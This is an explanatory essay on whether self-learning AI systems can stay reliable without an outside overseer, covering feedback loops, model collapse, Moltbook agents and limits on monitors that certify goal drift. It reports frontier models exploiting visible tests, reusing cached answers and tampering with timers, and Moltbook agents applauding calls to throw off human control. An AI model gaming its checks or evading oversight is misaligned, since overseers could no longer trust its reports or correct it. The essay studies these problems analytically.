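# Can a self-learning AI system stay reliable without an overseer outside its learning loop?

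## What a self-learning system is, and what can stand outside its learning loop

A self-learning system is an AI system that keeps changing its own parameters, memory or code from experience, without people choosing each change. Examples include a spam filter that adjusts itself after every message, a coding agent that rewrites its own tools after each task, and a language model that grades its own answers and trains on those with the highest grades. The version someone tested last month may therefore differ from the one running today. One view holds that a self-learning system, left to itself, drifts until nobody can trust its outputs, and that only an outside overseer can guarantee this won't happen. An overseer here means a person, an institution or a separate machine that can judge the learner and stop, correct or reverse its changes.

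### The parts of a learning loop

The learning loop is the cycle that such a system repeats: it acts, receives a signal about the result, and updates. The learner is whatever changes, for instance the weights of a neural network or the word counts of a simple spam filter. Its output may be a label, a chess move or a line of code. A signal then comes back that grades the output, and an update rule converts the signal into a change in the learner. Behind the signal lies a standard, which settles why one result counts as better than another. In symbols, a learner in state $\theta_t$ that receives input $x_t$, produces output $y_t$ and gets signal $s_t$ moves to

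$$\theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, x_t, y_t, s_t)$$

where $U$ is the update rule. The standard has no letter of its own in this formula. It enters through $s_t$, which makes it easy to overlook. A chess program can detect that the opposing king is in checkmate, but nothing on the board makes checkmate a good result. Someone has to supply that.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical rewards, separates the learner from the source of its reward by definition. In Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an agent selects an action at each time step and, one step later, receives a reward and a new state from its environment. The chapter treats the computation of the reward as outside the agent, even when it runs on hardware inside the same robot, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at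 will. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, so the reward stays outside even if the agent knows exactly how it is computed. Similarly, something can be called outside the learning loop if the learner's updates do not change it and it does not come only from the learner's own state.

A learning signal usually stands in for something harder to measure, so a system can score well on the signal without doing what its designers meant it to measure. This is called reward hacking. If designers reward a chess program for capturing pieces, it may find ways to capture pieces and lose the game. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives a stricter, formal definition, in which hacking occurs when an agent finds a way of acting that maximises a proxy reward $r_{\text{proxy}}$ while lowering the true objective $r_{\text{true}}$. The first definition also covers exploits that merely fail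 to improve the true objective. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR reported frontier models that exploited visible tests, reused cached answers or tampered with the timer that measured their performance. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, extends the problem beyond reinforcement learning to any system that maximises an objective, and recommends distrusting a newly designed objective even after extensive experiments.

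### Frozen models and models that keep learning

Many AI products run on a frozen model, meaning that developers stop training it before they test and release it. A frozen model can still behave unexpectedly, especially on inputs that its training data covered badly. But because the model doesn't change, earlier test results still apply to it months later.

In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) use "continuous learning" for incremental training that goes on while the system is in operation. They use "self-learning" for finding patterns without supervision, whether during operation or before it, though usage in the field is loose. Their concern is legal, because safety certification covers a particular version of a product, and a system that learns after certification may come to behave quite differently. Two copies of a robot placed in different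 buildings could come to behave differently from each other. Training on new patterns can also suddenly erase patterns the system learned earlier, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

The line between self-learning systems and frozen ones isn't sharp. A chatbot with fixed weights that writes notes into a memory and reads them back later is changing itself through that memory. A series of frozen models, each trained on text its predecessor wrote, also forms a learning loop, though each cycle may take months.

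### A closed loop need not be an isolated one

Control theory, the engineering discipline that deals with feedback, distinguishes between open-loop and closed-loop systems. In an open-loop system, the results of an action have no influence on the next action. For example, a boiler on a timer heats for two hours however warm the house is. In a closed-loop system, the results influence the next action, as when a thermostat compares the room's temperature with the one set on the dial and switches the boiler on or off accordingly. More generally, FBSwiki's *Introduction*, on the companion site to a textbook on feedback systems, defines a system as closed loop if its parts form a cycle in which each influences the others, and open loop if something breaks the cycle.

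By this definition every learning loop is closed. That does not make the learner isolated. An isolated learner is one whose next state depends only on its present state and on chance,

$$\theta_{t+1} = F(\theta_t, \xi_t)$$

where $\xi_t$ stands for random noise, so that no outside evidence enters at all. The thermostat is a closed loop that is wide open to the world, because its thermometer reads the room. To isolate it, one would have to disconnect the thermometer and give the controller its own forecast of the temperature instead. The cycle would go on running, and somebody could open a window without any effect on the boiler.

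Writers on AI often use "closed" for this second condition. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, describe a closed distributional loop as one in which a model generates examples and its successor trains mainly to match them. Closure in this sense leaves errors uncorrected, unlike in control engineering, where closing the loop is a way to correct them. They also distinguish isolation from autonomy. A machine that reads instruments, runs experiments and submits its conjectures to independent checkers may need almost no human labour without being isolated. The argument that a learner must drift depends on isolation, and a survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), points out that no practical system has to run in isolation.

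### One spam filter, taught three ways

To see what enters from outside in each case, suppose a mail provider first trains a spam filter on a few hundred correctly labelled messages and then lets it learn from the daily mail.

Letting the filter teach itself takes the least effort. It labels each new message and then updates as though someone had confirmed the label. If it wrongly files an invoice as spam, the words of that invoice count as slightly more suspicious, and the next invoice is more likely to be filed as spam too. The filter is not fully isolated, since new mail from outside still shows which words now occur together, but it gets no direct information about whether its verdicts were right. (For complete isolation, it would have to write its own practice mail as well.) *Combining Self-labeling with Selective Sampling* (2023) describes an experiment of this kind on a data set of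 wines. Without a screening step for the self-made labels, a small neural network accumulated wrong labels faster in the early phase when it started from fewer true ones. However, the wrong labels did less damage than one might expect. Starting from 500 true labels, the screened and unscreened versions reached almost the same accuracy, although their shares of wrong labels differed by nearly 0.2.

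Large mail services instead learn from their users' judgements. *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009) describes how services such as Yahoo! Mail and Gmail train their filters on the messages that users mark as spam or as legitimate. This brings human judgement about particular messages into the learning loop, along with human mistakes. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports that people whom researchers ask to sort messages get 3% to 7% of them wrong. Labels from the "report spam" button may be less accurate, because the system counts every unreported message as legitimate. The filter also affects which of its mistakes users correct. Few people look through the junk folder, so they correct wrongly discarded mail less often than spam in the inbox.

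Even so, a small number of outside labels can greatly reduce errors. Cormack and Mojdeh, in *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, ran several filters over 123,100 messages and set each to lose the same 0.63% of legitimate mail. A commercial desktop filter missed 6.64% of the spam. A filter that could ask a simulated user about at most 1,000 messages missed 0.04%. On a second stream of mail, labelled by its real recipient, the user-trained filter again missed 0.04%, while a webmail service's built-in filter missed 0.81%.

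Cormack and Mojdeh's main experiment involved no user and trained new filters only on the commercial filter's verdicts. One new filter, which used a simple word-counting method, missed only 0.29% of the spam. Another, of the same type as the successful user-trained filter, missed 5.98% because it had learned to reproduce the commercial filter's errors. The commercial filter matched messages against a database of reported spam, so its verdicts carried outside information that the new filters did not have. Whether a new filter could improve on those verdicts depended on whether it treated the errors in them as random noise or learned them as a pattern.

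Samples that people have checked by hand are the most labour-intensive source of labels. For a series of public filter evaluations, the organisers labelled messages according to a written definition, which began "Unsolicited, unwanted email that was sent indiscriminately" and covered only senders with no current relationship to the recipient. Cormack and Kołcz put the error in these labels at around 0.5%. Accurate labels matter most when the sample is used as a test. If 6% of the test labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% will show an error between 5.5% and 6.5%, and one with a true rate of 1.0% will show between 5.0% and 7.0%, so the worse filter may get the better score.

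A hand-checked sample also provides a specification, an explicit statement of what counts as correct, which no amount of data about e-mail could have supplied. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) deals with messages that one reasonable user would call spam and another would want to keep. Even an optimal filter performs badly on these messages unless it accounts for each user's preferences.

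### Four things that can stand outside

The mail provider has four different things at its disposal, and arguments about oversight often treat them as one.

Evidence is information that the learner did not generate, such as a user's click, a measurement, the result of a game or the verdict of a proof checker. It bears on particular outputs. A fixed test, such as the hand-checked sample kept out of training, judges today's filter and last month's by the same standard, though it becomes less representative as spammers change their wording. An automatic supervisor can act on the test's results. For example, the provider might have a separate program run the test every night and restore yesterday's filter whenever the error rate passes a limit. Somebody had to choose that limit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, use the term "principal" for the person or institution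 with authority over the goal, here whoever may decide that newsletters count as spam and may change that decision later. They argue that clarifying what the principal already wants is a matter of information, but setting or revising the goal requires standing conferred by institutional rules.

Only a supervisor or a principal with the power to intervene is an overseer in the sense used above, since a click or a test cannot stop anything by itself. A separate component is also not necessarily outside the learning loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes that when the part that generates answers and the part that evaluates them share the same weights, their biases are correlated. The evaluator then adds little information that the generator lacked. Similarly, a manager who reads only the filter's own summary of its performance has full authority but almost no independent evidence.

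### What "reliable" means, and what a guarantee would take

International engineering standards define reliability as the ability to perform required functions under stated conditions for a stated time. In *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, Lin and Zhang (2025) describe how these functions have grown from consistent, accurate prediction in classifiers to include safely pursuing the right goal in agents that plan and act. For such an agent, a misaligned goal therefore counts as a failure of reliability.

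That leaves two meanings: staying accurate, and staying within the authorised goal and limits. A system can do one without the other. Suppose many users press "report spam" on newsletters they once signed up for, because it is quicker than unsubscribing. A spam filter trained on those clicks may predict them very well and start to hide mail that isn't spam by the provider's written definition. Its predictions are accurate, but its goal has shifted from catching spam to predicting clicks. The reverse happens when the filter keeps to the provider's definition but fails to recognise a new kind of fraud. Drift is a cumulative movement away from either the truth or the authorised goal, and a remedy for one kind may do nothing for the other.

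People also confuse three claims about overseers: that an overseer is useful, that one is necessary, and that one is sufficient for a guarantee. An experiment in which supervised systems do better on average is evidence that overseers are useful, but it doesn't settle whether they are necessary or sufficient. A single system that provably stays reliable without an overseer would show that overseers aren't necessary, though they could still be useful. A single case in which an overseer had the power to intervene but missed the error shows that an overseer isn't sufficient. A guarantee also requires more than a high success rate. A filter that catches 99.96% of spam is excellent, but it may still miss the next spam message. Li and colleagues require a certifying monitor to be correct on every run that the deployment assumptions allow, and they accept that machines can do much more of the checking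 when a high probability of being correct is enough.

Five positions compete over these claims:

- An isolated learner drifts and cannot certify itself, so an overseer outside the loop must hold the standard; Li and colleagues defend the part of this that concerns goals, which in their view people or institutions must authorise and revise.
- Outside evidence is enough, whether or not a person supplies it, because what matters to Zenil and colleagues is that something independent of the system can still prove it wrong.
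- Designers can build stability into the loop itself, as control engineers do, provided that they avoid the instability that badly designed feedback can cause.
- A learner can check its own changes by installing a new version only when a verifier, a procedure that accepts or rejects changes, approves it, although *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) sets out a theorem that, for sufficiently expressive programs, no computable verifier that always returns an answer can approve every real improvement and nothing else.
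- Even an outside overseer guarantees nothing, since people who check AI output miss errors and sometimes turn correct answers into wrong ones, as Li and colleagues themselves acknowledge.

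## The case that an isolated learner must drift

The worry that learning machines need an overseer is almost as old as the machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener discussed checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Such a program periodically reviewed its past games and worked out which weighting of its factors (captured pieces, mobility and so on) best matched the games it had won. Wiener thought the makers of such machines could not fully control them. He allowed that people may eventually understand any machine, but it may have finished its task by then, so human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before learning that production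 should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have switched the factory off at any time, but didn't know there was a reason to.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, took the opposing view. In a passage in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he held that, malfunctions aside, a machine puts out only what people have put in, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them. The modern argument for drift starts from a premise close to Samuel's but reaches a conclusion closer to Wiener's. If a machine can put out only what people have put in, one that learns only from itself has no source of correction.

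*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* (Worley, 2024) turns the older worry into a policy by applying the distinction between open and closed loops to AI. An open-loop system can't improve itself, so someone else has to improve it and can apply judgement each time. Worley therefore proposes a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially AI that improves itself or trains other AI. Worley guesses, without a calculation, that this would make people perhaps 20% safer, and lists five problems with the proposal. For example, two open-loop systems can combine into a closed one, and a closed-loop system may pass for an open-loop one until it is too late to control. A commenter added that factories have run closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s, within preset limits on how far and how fast the controller may adjust anything. A blanket moratorium would presumably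 cover those too.

The argument for drift concerns a learner that lacks both outside evidence and human judgement at the right moment. Wiener and Worley describe less extreme cases, in which the system lacks that judgement but still gets outside evidence. The checkers program Wiener describes learns from real wins and losses, and Worley's closed-loop example, a paperclip machine, can observe how many paperclips it makes.

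### What happens when a model copies itself

Suppose a language model writes some text, and its successor trains only to predict that text. Zenil and colleagues work out the ideal result. Let $Q$ be the first model's probability distribution over outputs and $R$ the successor's. Training usually minimises log-loss, which penalises the successor heavily whenever it gave a low probability to what actually came next. On average, this loss comes to

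$$L(R) = H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

The first term, the entropy of $Q$, doesn't depend on the successor. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $R$ departs from $Q$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy of its predecessor, which neither improves nor drifts. If the first model misspells "accommodate" a third of the time, so does the ideal second one.

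Real training uses a finite sample, and this is where the losses start. In the simplest model, the system draws $N$ outputs from its current distribution $q_t$, and the frequencies in that sample become the next distribution $q_{t+1}$. Zenil and colleagues measure variety by the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ, $V(q) = 1 - \sum_i q_i^2$, and give its expected value after one round as

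$$\mathbb{E}[V(q_{t+1}) \mid q_t] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) V(q_t)$$

The factor comes from the chance of picking the same item twice. If we pick two items at random from the sample, with replacement, they are the same item with probability $1/N$ and therefore match. Otherwise they are independent draws from the old distribution and differ with probability $V(q_t)$. With $N = 100$, each round removes 1% of the expected variety, and after 100 rounds about 37% is left. A chatbot with ten equally common greetings would start at $V = 0.9$ and fall to about 0.33 on average over those 100 rounds. With 10,000 draws per round, it would still have 99% of its starting variety.

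This loss doesn't move a greeting's share up or down on average. A greeting that makes up 1% of the output has a 37% chance of missing from a sample of 100, and once it is missing it can't come back. But when it appears, it is over-represented on average, and the two effects cancel, so its expected share stays at 1%. If the sample size never changes, eventually only one greeting is left, and the chance that it will be this one is also 1%.

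Zenil and colleagues stress that the result covers only this neutral resampling, not the training of neural networks in general. Even within the model, the loss of all variety depends on a fixed sample size. If the system draws 4 outputs in the first round, then 9, 16, 25 and so on, the expected fractions of variety kept each round multiply to a half, so half the variety is expected to survive indefinitely. This requires a sample of more than 10,000 by the hundredth round.

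### From lost variety to lost safety

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a self-learning society of AI agents loses safety in much the same way. They define an ideal distribution $\pi^*$, which gives every possible output the probability it would have under human safety standards. Nearly all of this probability falls on a set $\mathcal{S}$ of safe outputs, where "safety" is broad and includes factual accuracy. They measure drift as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \| P_t)$, where $P_t$ is the distribution from which the agents learn in round $t$. This becomes large when the system gives very little probability to outputs that people would want.

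In each round the agents pool their outputs, may filter them by a rule that depends only on their current state, and draw $N$ samples. Every agent then retrains to make those samples as probable as possible. Wang and colleagues assume isolation, so the human standard can affect the next state $\Theta_{t+1}$ only through the present state $\Theta_t$:

$$\pi^* \to \Theta_t \to \Theta_{t+1}$$

Whatever the agents know about human standards must then have been there at the start. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, applies to any chain of this kind. If $Z$ is computed from $Y$ alone, $Z$ can't contain more information about $X$ than $Y$ does, just as a photocopy of a photocopy can't restore a line that the first copy lost. Applied to the agents, it gives

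$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t)$$

where $I$ stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

The next step concerns safe behaviour that people rarely need. Suppose one reply in a thousand should tell a user with chest pain to call an ambulance. For any set of outputs $\mathcal{A}$, the chance that none of them appears among $N$ samples is

$$(1 - P_t(\mathcal{A}))^N \le e^{-N P_t(\mathcal{A})}$$

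If the agents train on 1,000 of their own replies, the chance that none contains the ambulance advice is about 37%. With 10,000 replies, it falls below one in 20,000. When the advice is missing, nothing in that round's training directly maintains it. Wang and colleagues assume that the agents are then less likely to give it in the next round, so it is more likely to be missing again.

The lost probability may move to unsafe outputs, such as telling the user to wait until morning. It may also stay within the safe set but concentrate on a few outputs, so that the chatbot answers every medical question with the same harmless sentence. Both shifts increase the divergence from $\pi^*$. Wang and colleagues conclude that no agent society can combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and constant safety.

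### Where the proof needs more than the inequality

The data-processing inequality implies that an isolated system cannot gain information about the human standard, but the amount it has may stay the same forever. A system that keeps an unaltered copy of its first version loses none of that information, however much the working version changes.

The amount of information also doesn't determine how well the system behaves. A spam filter that reverses all its verdicts still contains exactly as much information about the right answers. Behaviour can also improve while information stays constant, because a learner may not yet have worked out what its own data imply. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list of zeros that has a single 1 in an unknown position. If the list has 1,024 entries, finding the 1 provides 10 bits. A learner that has read half the list has gained 5.5 bits on average,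 and one that has read all of it has gained all 10, although no new data have arrived.

The inequality does rule out learning something about the outside world that the starting state didn't contain. If the first version has a false belief that nothing in its own data contradicts, an isolated learner can't discover the error. It also can't learn that people have since changed a standard. This seriously limits correction, but it doesn't show that a system must get worse.

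The decline comes from the assumption about missing behaviour, which Wang and colleagues list as Assumption 2.2. It covers rounds in which neither the behaviour nor anything sufficiently similar appears in the training sample. If the behaviour had probability $p_t$ before such a round, its expected probability afterwards has an upper limit:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}] \le (1-\eta)\,p_t + r_N$$

Here $\eta$ is a fraction between 0 and 1, and $r_N$ is a remainder. The right-hand side is lower than $p_t$ only if $r_N$ is smaller than $\eta p_t$, which is tiny for rare behaviour. The theorem assumes that the network forgets the ambulance advice while it trains on recipes and tax questions. This is plausible, since neural networks often forget behaviour they are no longer trained on, but it needs to be measured for each network.

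The assumption also leaves out the rounds in which the behaviour does appear. In neutral resampling, a behaviour with a share of $1/N$ drops to zero in about 37% of rounds, but in the others its share rises to about $1.6/N$ on average, so the overall average stays exactly $1/N$. The average declines only if something else works against safe behaviour in particular.

The divergence can still grow without such a force, and this may be the best version of the argument. Because of the logarithm in its definition, a fall in the probability of a wanted output raises the divergence more than an equal rise would lower it. Random fluctuations therefore increase the divergence on average, and it becomes infinite if a wanted output disappears completely. With a fixed sample size, almost every output will eventually disappear. However, this includes rare unsafe outputs. The chatbot that gives the same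 harmless sentence in reply to every medical question would be useless to someone with chest pain, and its divergence from the human standard is rightly large, but it wouldn't give anyone instructions for a poison. A rising divergence can therefore mean that a system is becoming less useful or that it is becoming less safe.

The formal result is weaker than the claim of impossibility. Its corollary assumes that parts of the safe set have already become rare during training. Under that condition, isolated self-evolution "typically moves toward the degradation of the safety distribution".

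Wang and colleagues also appeal to the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy, or disorder, of an isolated physical system doesn't decrease. They describe safety as an ordered, low-entropy state that needs outside energy to maintain. The comparison is suggestive but proves nothing by itself, and drift can also lower entropy. Resampling makes outputs more alike, and an agent that endlessly repeats one sentence has the lowest possible output entropy. A learner without outside information also isn't physically isolated, because it still draws electricity. With power and error correction, computer memory can preserve a file for years without any new information about what the file should contain.

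### Moltbook was not a closed society

The paper's title refers to Moltbook, a forum in the style of Reddit that opened in late January 2026 for AI agents only. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior*, agents check the site every few hours and decide whether to post, while humans may only watch. Wang and colleagues treat it as a closed system and describe six episodes, in three groups:

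- **Loss of contact with facts.** Agents joined and elaborated an invented crustacean religion, Crustafarianism. Others applauded a post by an agent named WinWard that called on machines to throw off human control.
- **Failure of safety training.** Agents added details to a plan for destroying human civilisation. Some also joked along with an agent that had published an OpenAI access key, although the same replies warned others not to use the key and recommended replacing it.
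- **Breakdown of communication.** One agent answered a call to overthrow humanity by repeating the same compliment about "architecture". Several others took up a proposed machine language built from 256 logical symbols.

These are individual threads, chosen because they were alarming, and they don't show whether such behaviour became more common over time. They also don't fit the theorem, which describes retraining a model on a sample of its own posts. The agents instead post based on their human creators' instructions, the context they have accumulated and whatever they read on the site, according to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), which followed the site for eight months. The paper also cites an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents.

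How much those people intervened is harder to establish. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) estimates it from the timing of posts. The standard agent software runs on a schedule, so evenly spaced posts suggest an agent acting alone, and irregular ones suggest a person prompting it. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. The account that founded Crustafarianism posted irregularly. WinWard was one of four accounts, apparently under common control, that together wrote about 32% of all comments. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of all posts to 0.06% after a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to log their agents in again.

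Timing is indirect evidence. It had no significant association with the wording of posts or the profiles of the agents' owners, so the label on any one account is uncertain. But Ning Li also reports that a security flaw allowed people to post directly as any agent. Because people could intervene in so many ways, Moltbook can't show what agents do without outside influence.

### An experiment without a comparison group

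Wang and colleagues also experimented with agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model. In one version, a questioner agent wrote questions, a solver agent trained on them, and the solver's results were used to train the questioner. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a memory. Both versions ran for 20 rounds. The researchers tested the agents from every round with 50 harmful requests, combined with an automated attack designed to break a model's safety training, and with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that models often answer falsely.

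In the questioner–solver version, the average harmfulness of replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. More attacks succeeded, and TruthfulQA scores fell. The agents with a memory lost their resistance to attacks more slowly but their truthfulness faster. These declines are evidence that self-learning can erode safety, though the starting score of 3.6 means that the attack already drew harmful replies before most of the training.

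Wang and colleagues don't report a second group of agents that went through the same 20 rounds with outside feedback, so their study doesn't show that isolation caused the decline. Further training might have weakened the safety of these models whatever the source of the training signal.

It is also unclear how isolated the agents were. The questioner–solver version follows a framework from Meta, which *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) describes as self-evolution without training data, meaning without questions and answers written by people. Both agents in the original framework use a search engine over English Wikipedia, and the questioner has to base its questions on the passages it retrieves, so human-written evidence enters in every round. Wang and colleagues' system could be isolated only if they removed the search engine, which would have made it a different framework.

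With the search engine, the original framework improved for a while. Over three iterations, the average score of the smaller of Meta's two models on seven question-answering tests rose from 0.304 to 0.326. The larger model's score rose from 0.366 to 0.372, then fell to 0.360, and Yue and colleagues found little or no gain from continuing. These tests measure how well a model finds facts, and a model may get better at that while becoming easier to attack.

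Other experiments give firmer evidence that self-learning reduces safety, but less support for the claim that isolation is the reason. In *SEABench* (2026), self-evolving agents had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%), while unevolved agents had 833 in the same number of attempts (24%). The self-evolving agents adapted under pressure from users and their environment, so they were responding to outside signals. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents for up to 800 learning steps and found that they became less safe even when they learned only from harmless tasks. The main cause was experience of carrying tasks out, which made the agents more inclined to carry out unsafe ones too. This drift has a direction, unlike drift from neutral resampling, and isolation doesn't cause it. A loop with plenty of outside evidence about whether tasks succeed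 could drift in the same way if none of that evidence concerned safety.

### The proposed remedies

Wang and colleagues propose four remedies but test none of them. The first is a verifier that removes unsafe or false material before the agents train on it. They compare it to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that lowers entropy by sorting molecules. The verifier could be a set of fixed rules, which is fast but misses new kinds of harm, or a person who occasionally reviews part of the data. The second remedy is to compare the agents with the original model at regular intervals and restore an earlier version if they have moved too far. The third is to keep outputs varied by making the agents' choice of words more random or by adding a small share of real-world data. The fourth is to have agents forget old knowledge and delete doubtful memories.

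Human review and real-world data clearly bring in something from outside, but more random wording and scheduled forgetting do not. If those two were enough to keep agents safe, an isolated society of agents could be safe. The comparison with the original model is a borderline case. If the stored copy counts as part of the system, no outside evidence has entered since the start, yet the copy preserves everything the first version contained about human standards. Frequent resets would then limit drift in a system that is still isolated, but would also undo some of what it has learned.

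Most items on the list also work without a human supervisor. *Model Collapse without Human Intelligence*, a blog post that gives the strongest popular version of the argument, claims that supervision by human intelligence is necessary because models trained on their own output decline. It relies on a supposed law that functional information stays stable or declines unless a conscious intelligence sustains it. The data-processing inequality contains no such condition, and the mathematics is the same whether new information comes from a person, a thermometer or a proof checker.

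*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reviews evidence that safety declines when agents change their models, memories, tools or workflows. In one case, an agent that operates a computer through its screen completed 39.5% of unsafe tasks before self-evolution and 55.3% afterwards. The survey was published nine months after the claimed impossibility result, but it still treats as an open question whether a loop with no human input can preserve a safety property from one cycle to the next.

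## The case that a system cannot certify itself, so people must hold the standard

Somebody must be able to tell if an isolated learner has drifted, whether or not drift is inevitable. Suppose a coding agent has run for a month and its logs still describe the goal that its owner set. Li and colleagues argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that the logs may not be enough to determine whether the agent still serves that goal, and that no algorithm can determine this in advance for every system. They also argue that people or institutions must keep the right to set and change the goal. They use "anchor" to mean any point where outside information or human judgement enters a system that otherwise runs by itself.

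### Two runs with the same record

A system's record, as Li and colleagues define it, is everything the system can read: inputs, internal states, outputs, logs, and its own code if it has access to that. Let $\sigma$ be the record, $E$ the environment and $\delta(\sigma, E)$ the distance between the goal the system is really pursuing and the authorised one. A monitor $M$ that reads only the record certifies the system if, on every run that the deployment allows,

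$$M(\sigma) = \text{“no drift”} \iff \delta(\sigma, E) = 0$$

The environment appears on the right-hand side but not on the left. Suppose two runs in different environments leave the same record, but only one run has drifted. The monitor receives the same input in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. A more intelligent monitor doesn't help either, because the proof doesn't depend on how the monitor reaches its answer.

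Li and colleagues illustrate this with a reference in a paper's bibliography. The entry can list authors, a title, a journal and a year whether or not the cited work exists, so a reader has to search the literature to check. They report that early in 2026 about one in 277 biomedical papers cited a work that doesn't exist. They also describe a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. This came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media.

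These examples concern accuracy. For drift away from a goal, Li and colleagues describe a coding agent that has to update a particular service but can reach it only through an alias. The alias could lead to the right service in one environment and a different one in another. If the agent receives the same responses in both, its logs will also be identical. Nothing inside the agent has changed, so "drift" here covers more than a learner changing over many rounds of training. An authenticated identifier for the service would remove the ambiguity.

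The proof is short, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether such pairs of runs exist. Li and colleagues accept that this has to be established for each deployment, and that a goal set from outside doesn't create a pair by itself. If a chess program's goal is to play only legal moves, the list of its moves shows whether it succeeded. But if spam means unsolicited mail from senders with whom the recipient has no current relationship, the text of a message often won't show a spam filter whether the message is spam.

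One ambiguous pair rules out certification, but a monitor could still be right nearly all the time. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a limit for monitors that read a single transcript. It concerns balanced accuracy (BA), the average of the share of faulty runs that the monitor blocks and the share of good runs that it approves:

$$\mathrm{BA}(M) \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

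Here $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the probability distributions of transcripts from good and faulty runs. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any one set of transcripts. Suppose 30% of invented references lack page numbers, compared with 10% of real ones, and nothing else in the text distinguishes them. The distance is then 0.2, and no checker confined to the text can be right more than 60% of the time. If the two distributions were identical, the limit would be 50%.

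These limits apply equally to people. A lawyer who proofreads a report without opening the judgments it quotes is no better placed to check the quotations than a program that does the same, and both are worse placed than a program that looks the judgments up. *The Ineliminable Anchor* allows an anchor to be a sensor or a database. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on overseeing AI systems, represents human judgement, search results and sensor readings by the same mathematical object, an oracle that a program can query. The identical-records argument shows that some judgements need outside evidence, but the proof doesn't depend on who or what supplies it.

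### Reliable without a certificate

A system that nobody can certify may still be reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* discusses an example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, in which a driver called Roxanne has an accurate fuel gauge but has never checked it. Each time the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and counts the reading as correct. After many such readings, the gauge has a perfect score, as it would if it were stuck on "full". Her test therefore can't show that the gauge is reliable, even though it is. The 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid made a similar point about asking a man whether he is honest, since an honest man and a liar would both say yes.

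Aircraft engineers face a practical version of this problem because some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must have a probability of failure below $10^{-9}$ per hour. Demonstrating this by testing alone, with 95% confidence and assuming a constant failure rate, would take about three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, distinguish meeting such a requirement from demonstrating before operation that a system meets it. They found that even combined evidence from testing, design and good practice often fell short by several orders of magnitude. Yet Strigini (2025) describes scheduled civil air transport as remarkably safe.

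The absence of a certificate is therefore not evidence of drift. The absence still matters to whoever decides whether a system should keep running, because Roxanne would trust a broken gauge as much as a good one. Littlewood and Strigini think people should make that decision openly, as a question of acceptable risk, and not stretch the technical evidence beyond what it can prove.

An outside source may also be wrong. A literature database, for example, might list invented papers. If we may trust a source only after checking it against another, the second source needs a check as well, and eventually we return to one we have already used. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion, and it applies to human overseers as much as to databases.

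### No algorithm can vet every program in advance

The second result in *The Ineliminable Anchor* concerns the future, and it holds even for an inspector who has the system's complete code. It relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, somebody could write a program that runs it on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

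To apply this to goals, Li and colleagues take an arbitrary program $P$ with input $x$ and build an agent $S_{P,x}$ around it. The agent pursues its authorised goal while it runs $P$ in the background, one instruction at a time. If $P$ ever stops, the agent switches to a different goal and never switches back. Therefore,

$$S_{P,x} \text{ keeps its goal for ever} \iff P(x) \text{ never stops}$$

No algorithm can correctly classify all such agents, because one that did would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Using several verifiers together doesn't help, since a single computer could run them all. This is true whether the verifiers are inside or outside the learner.

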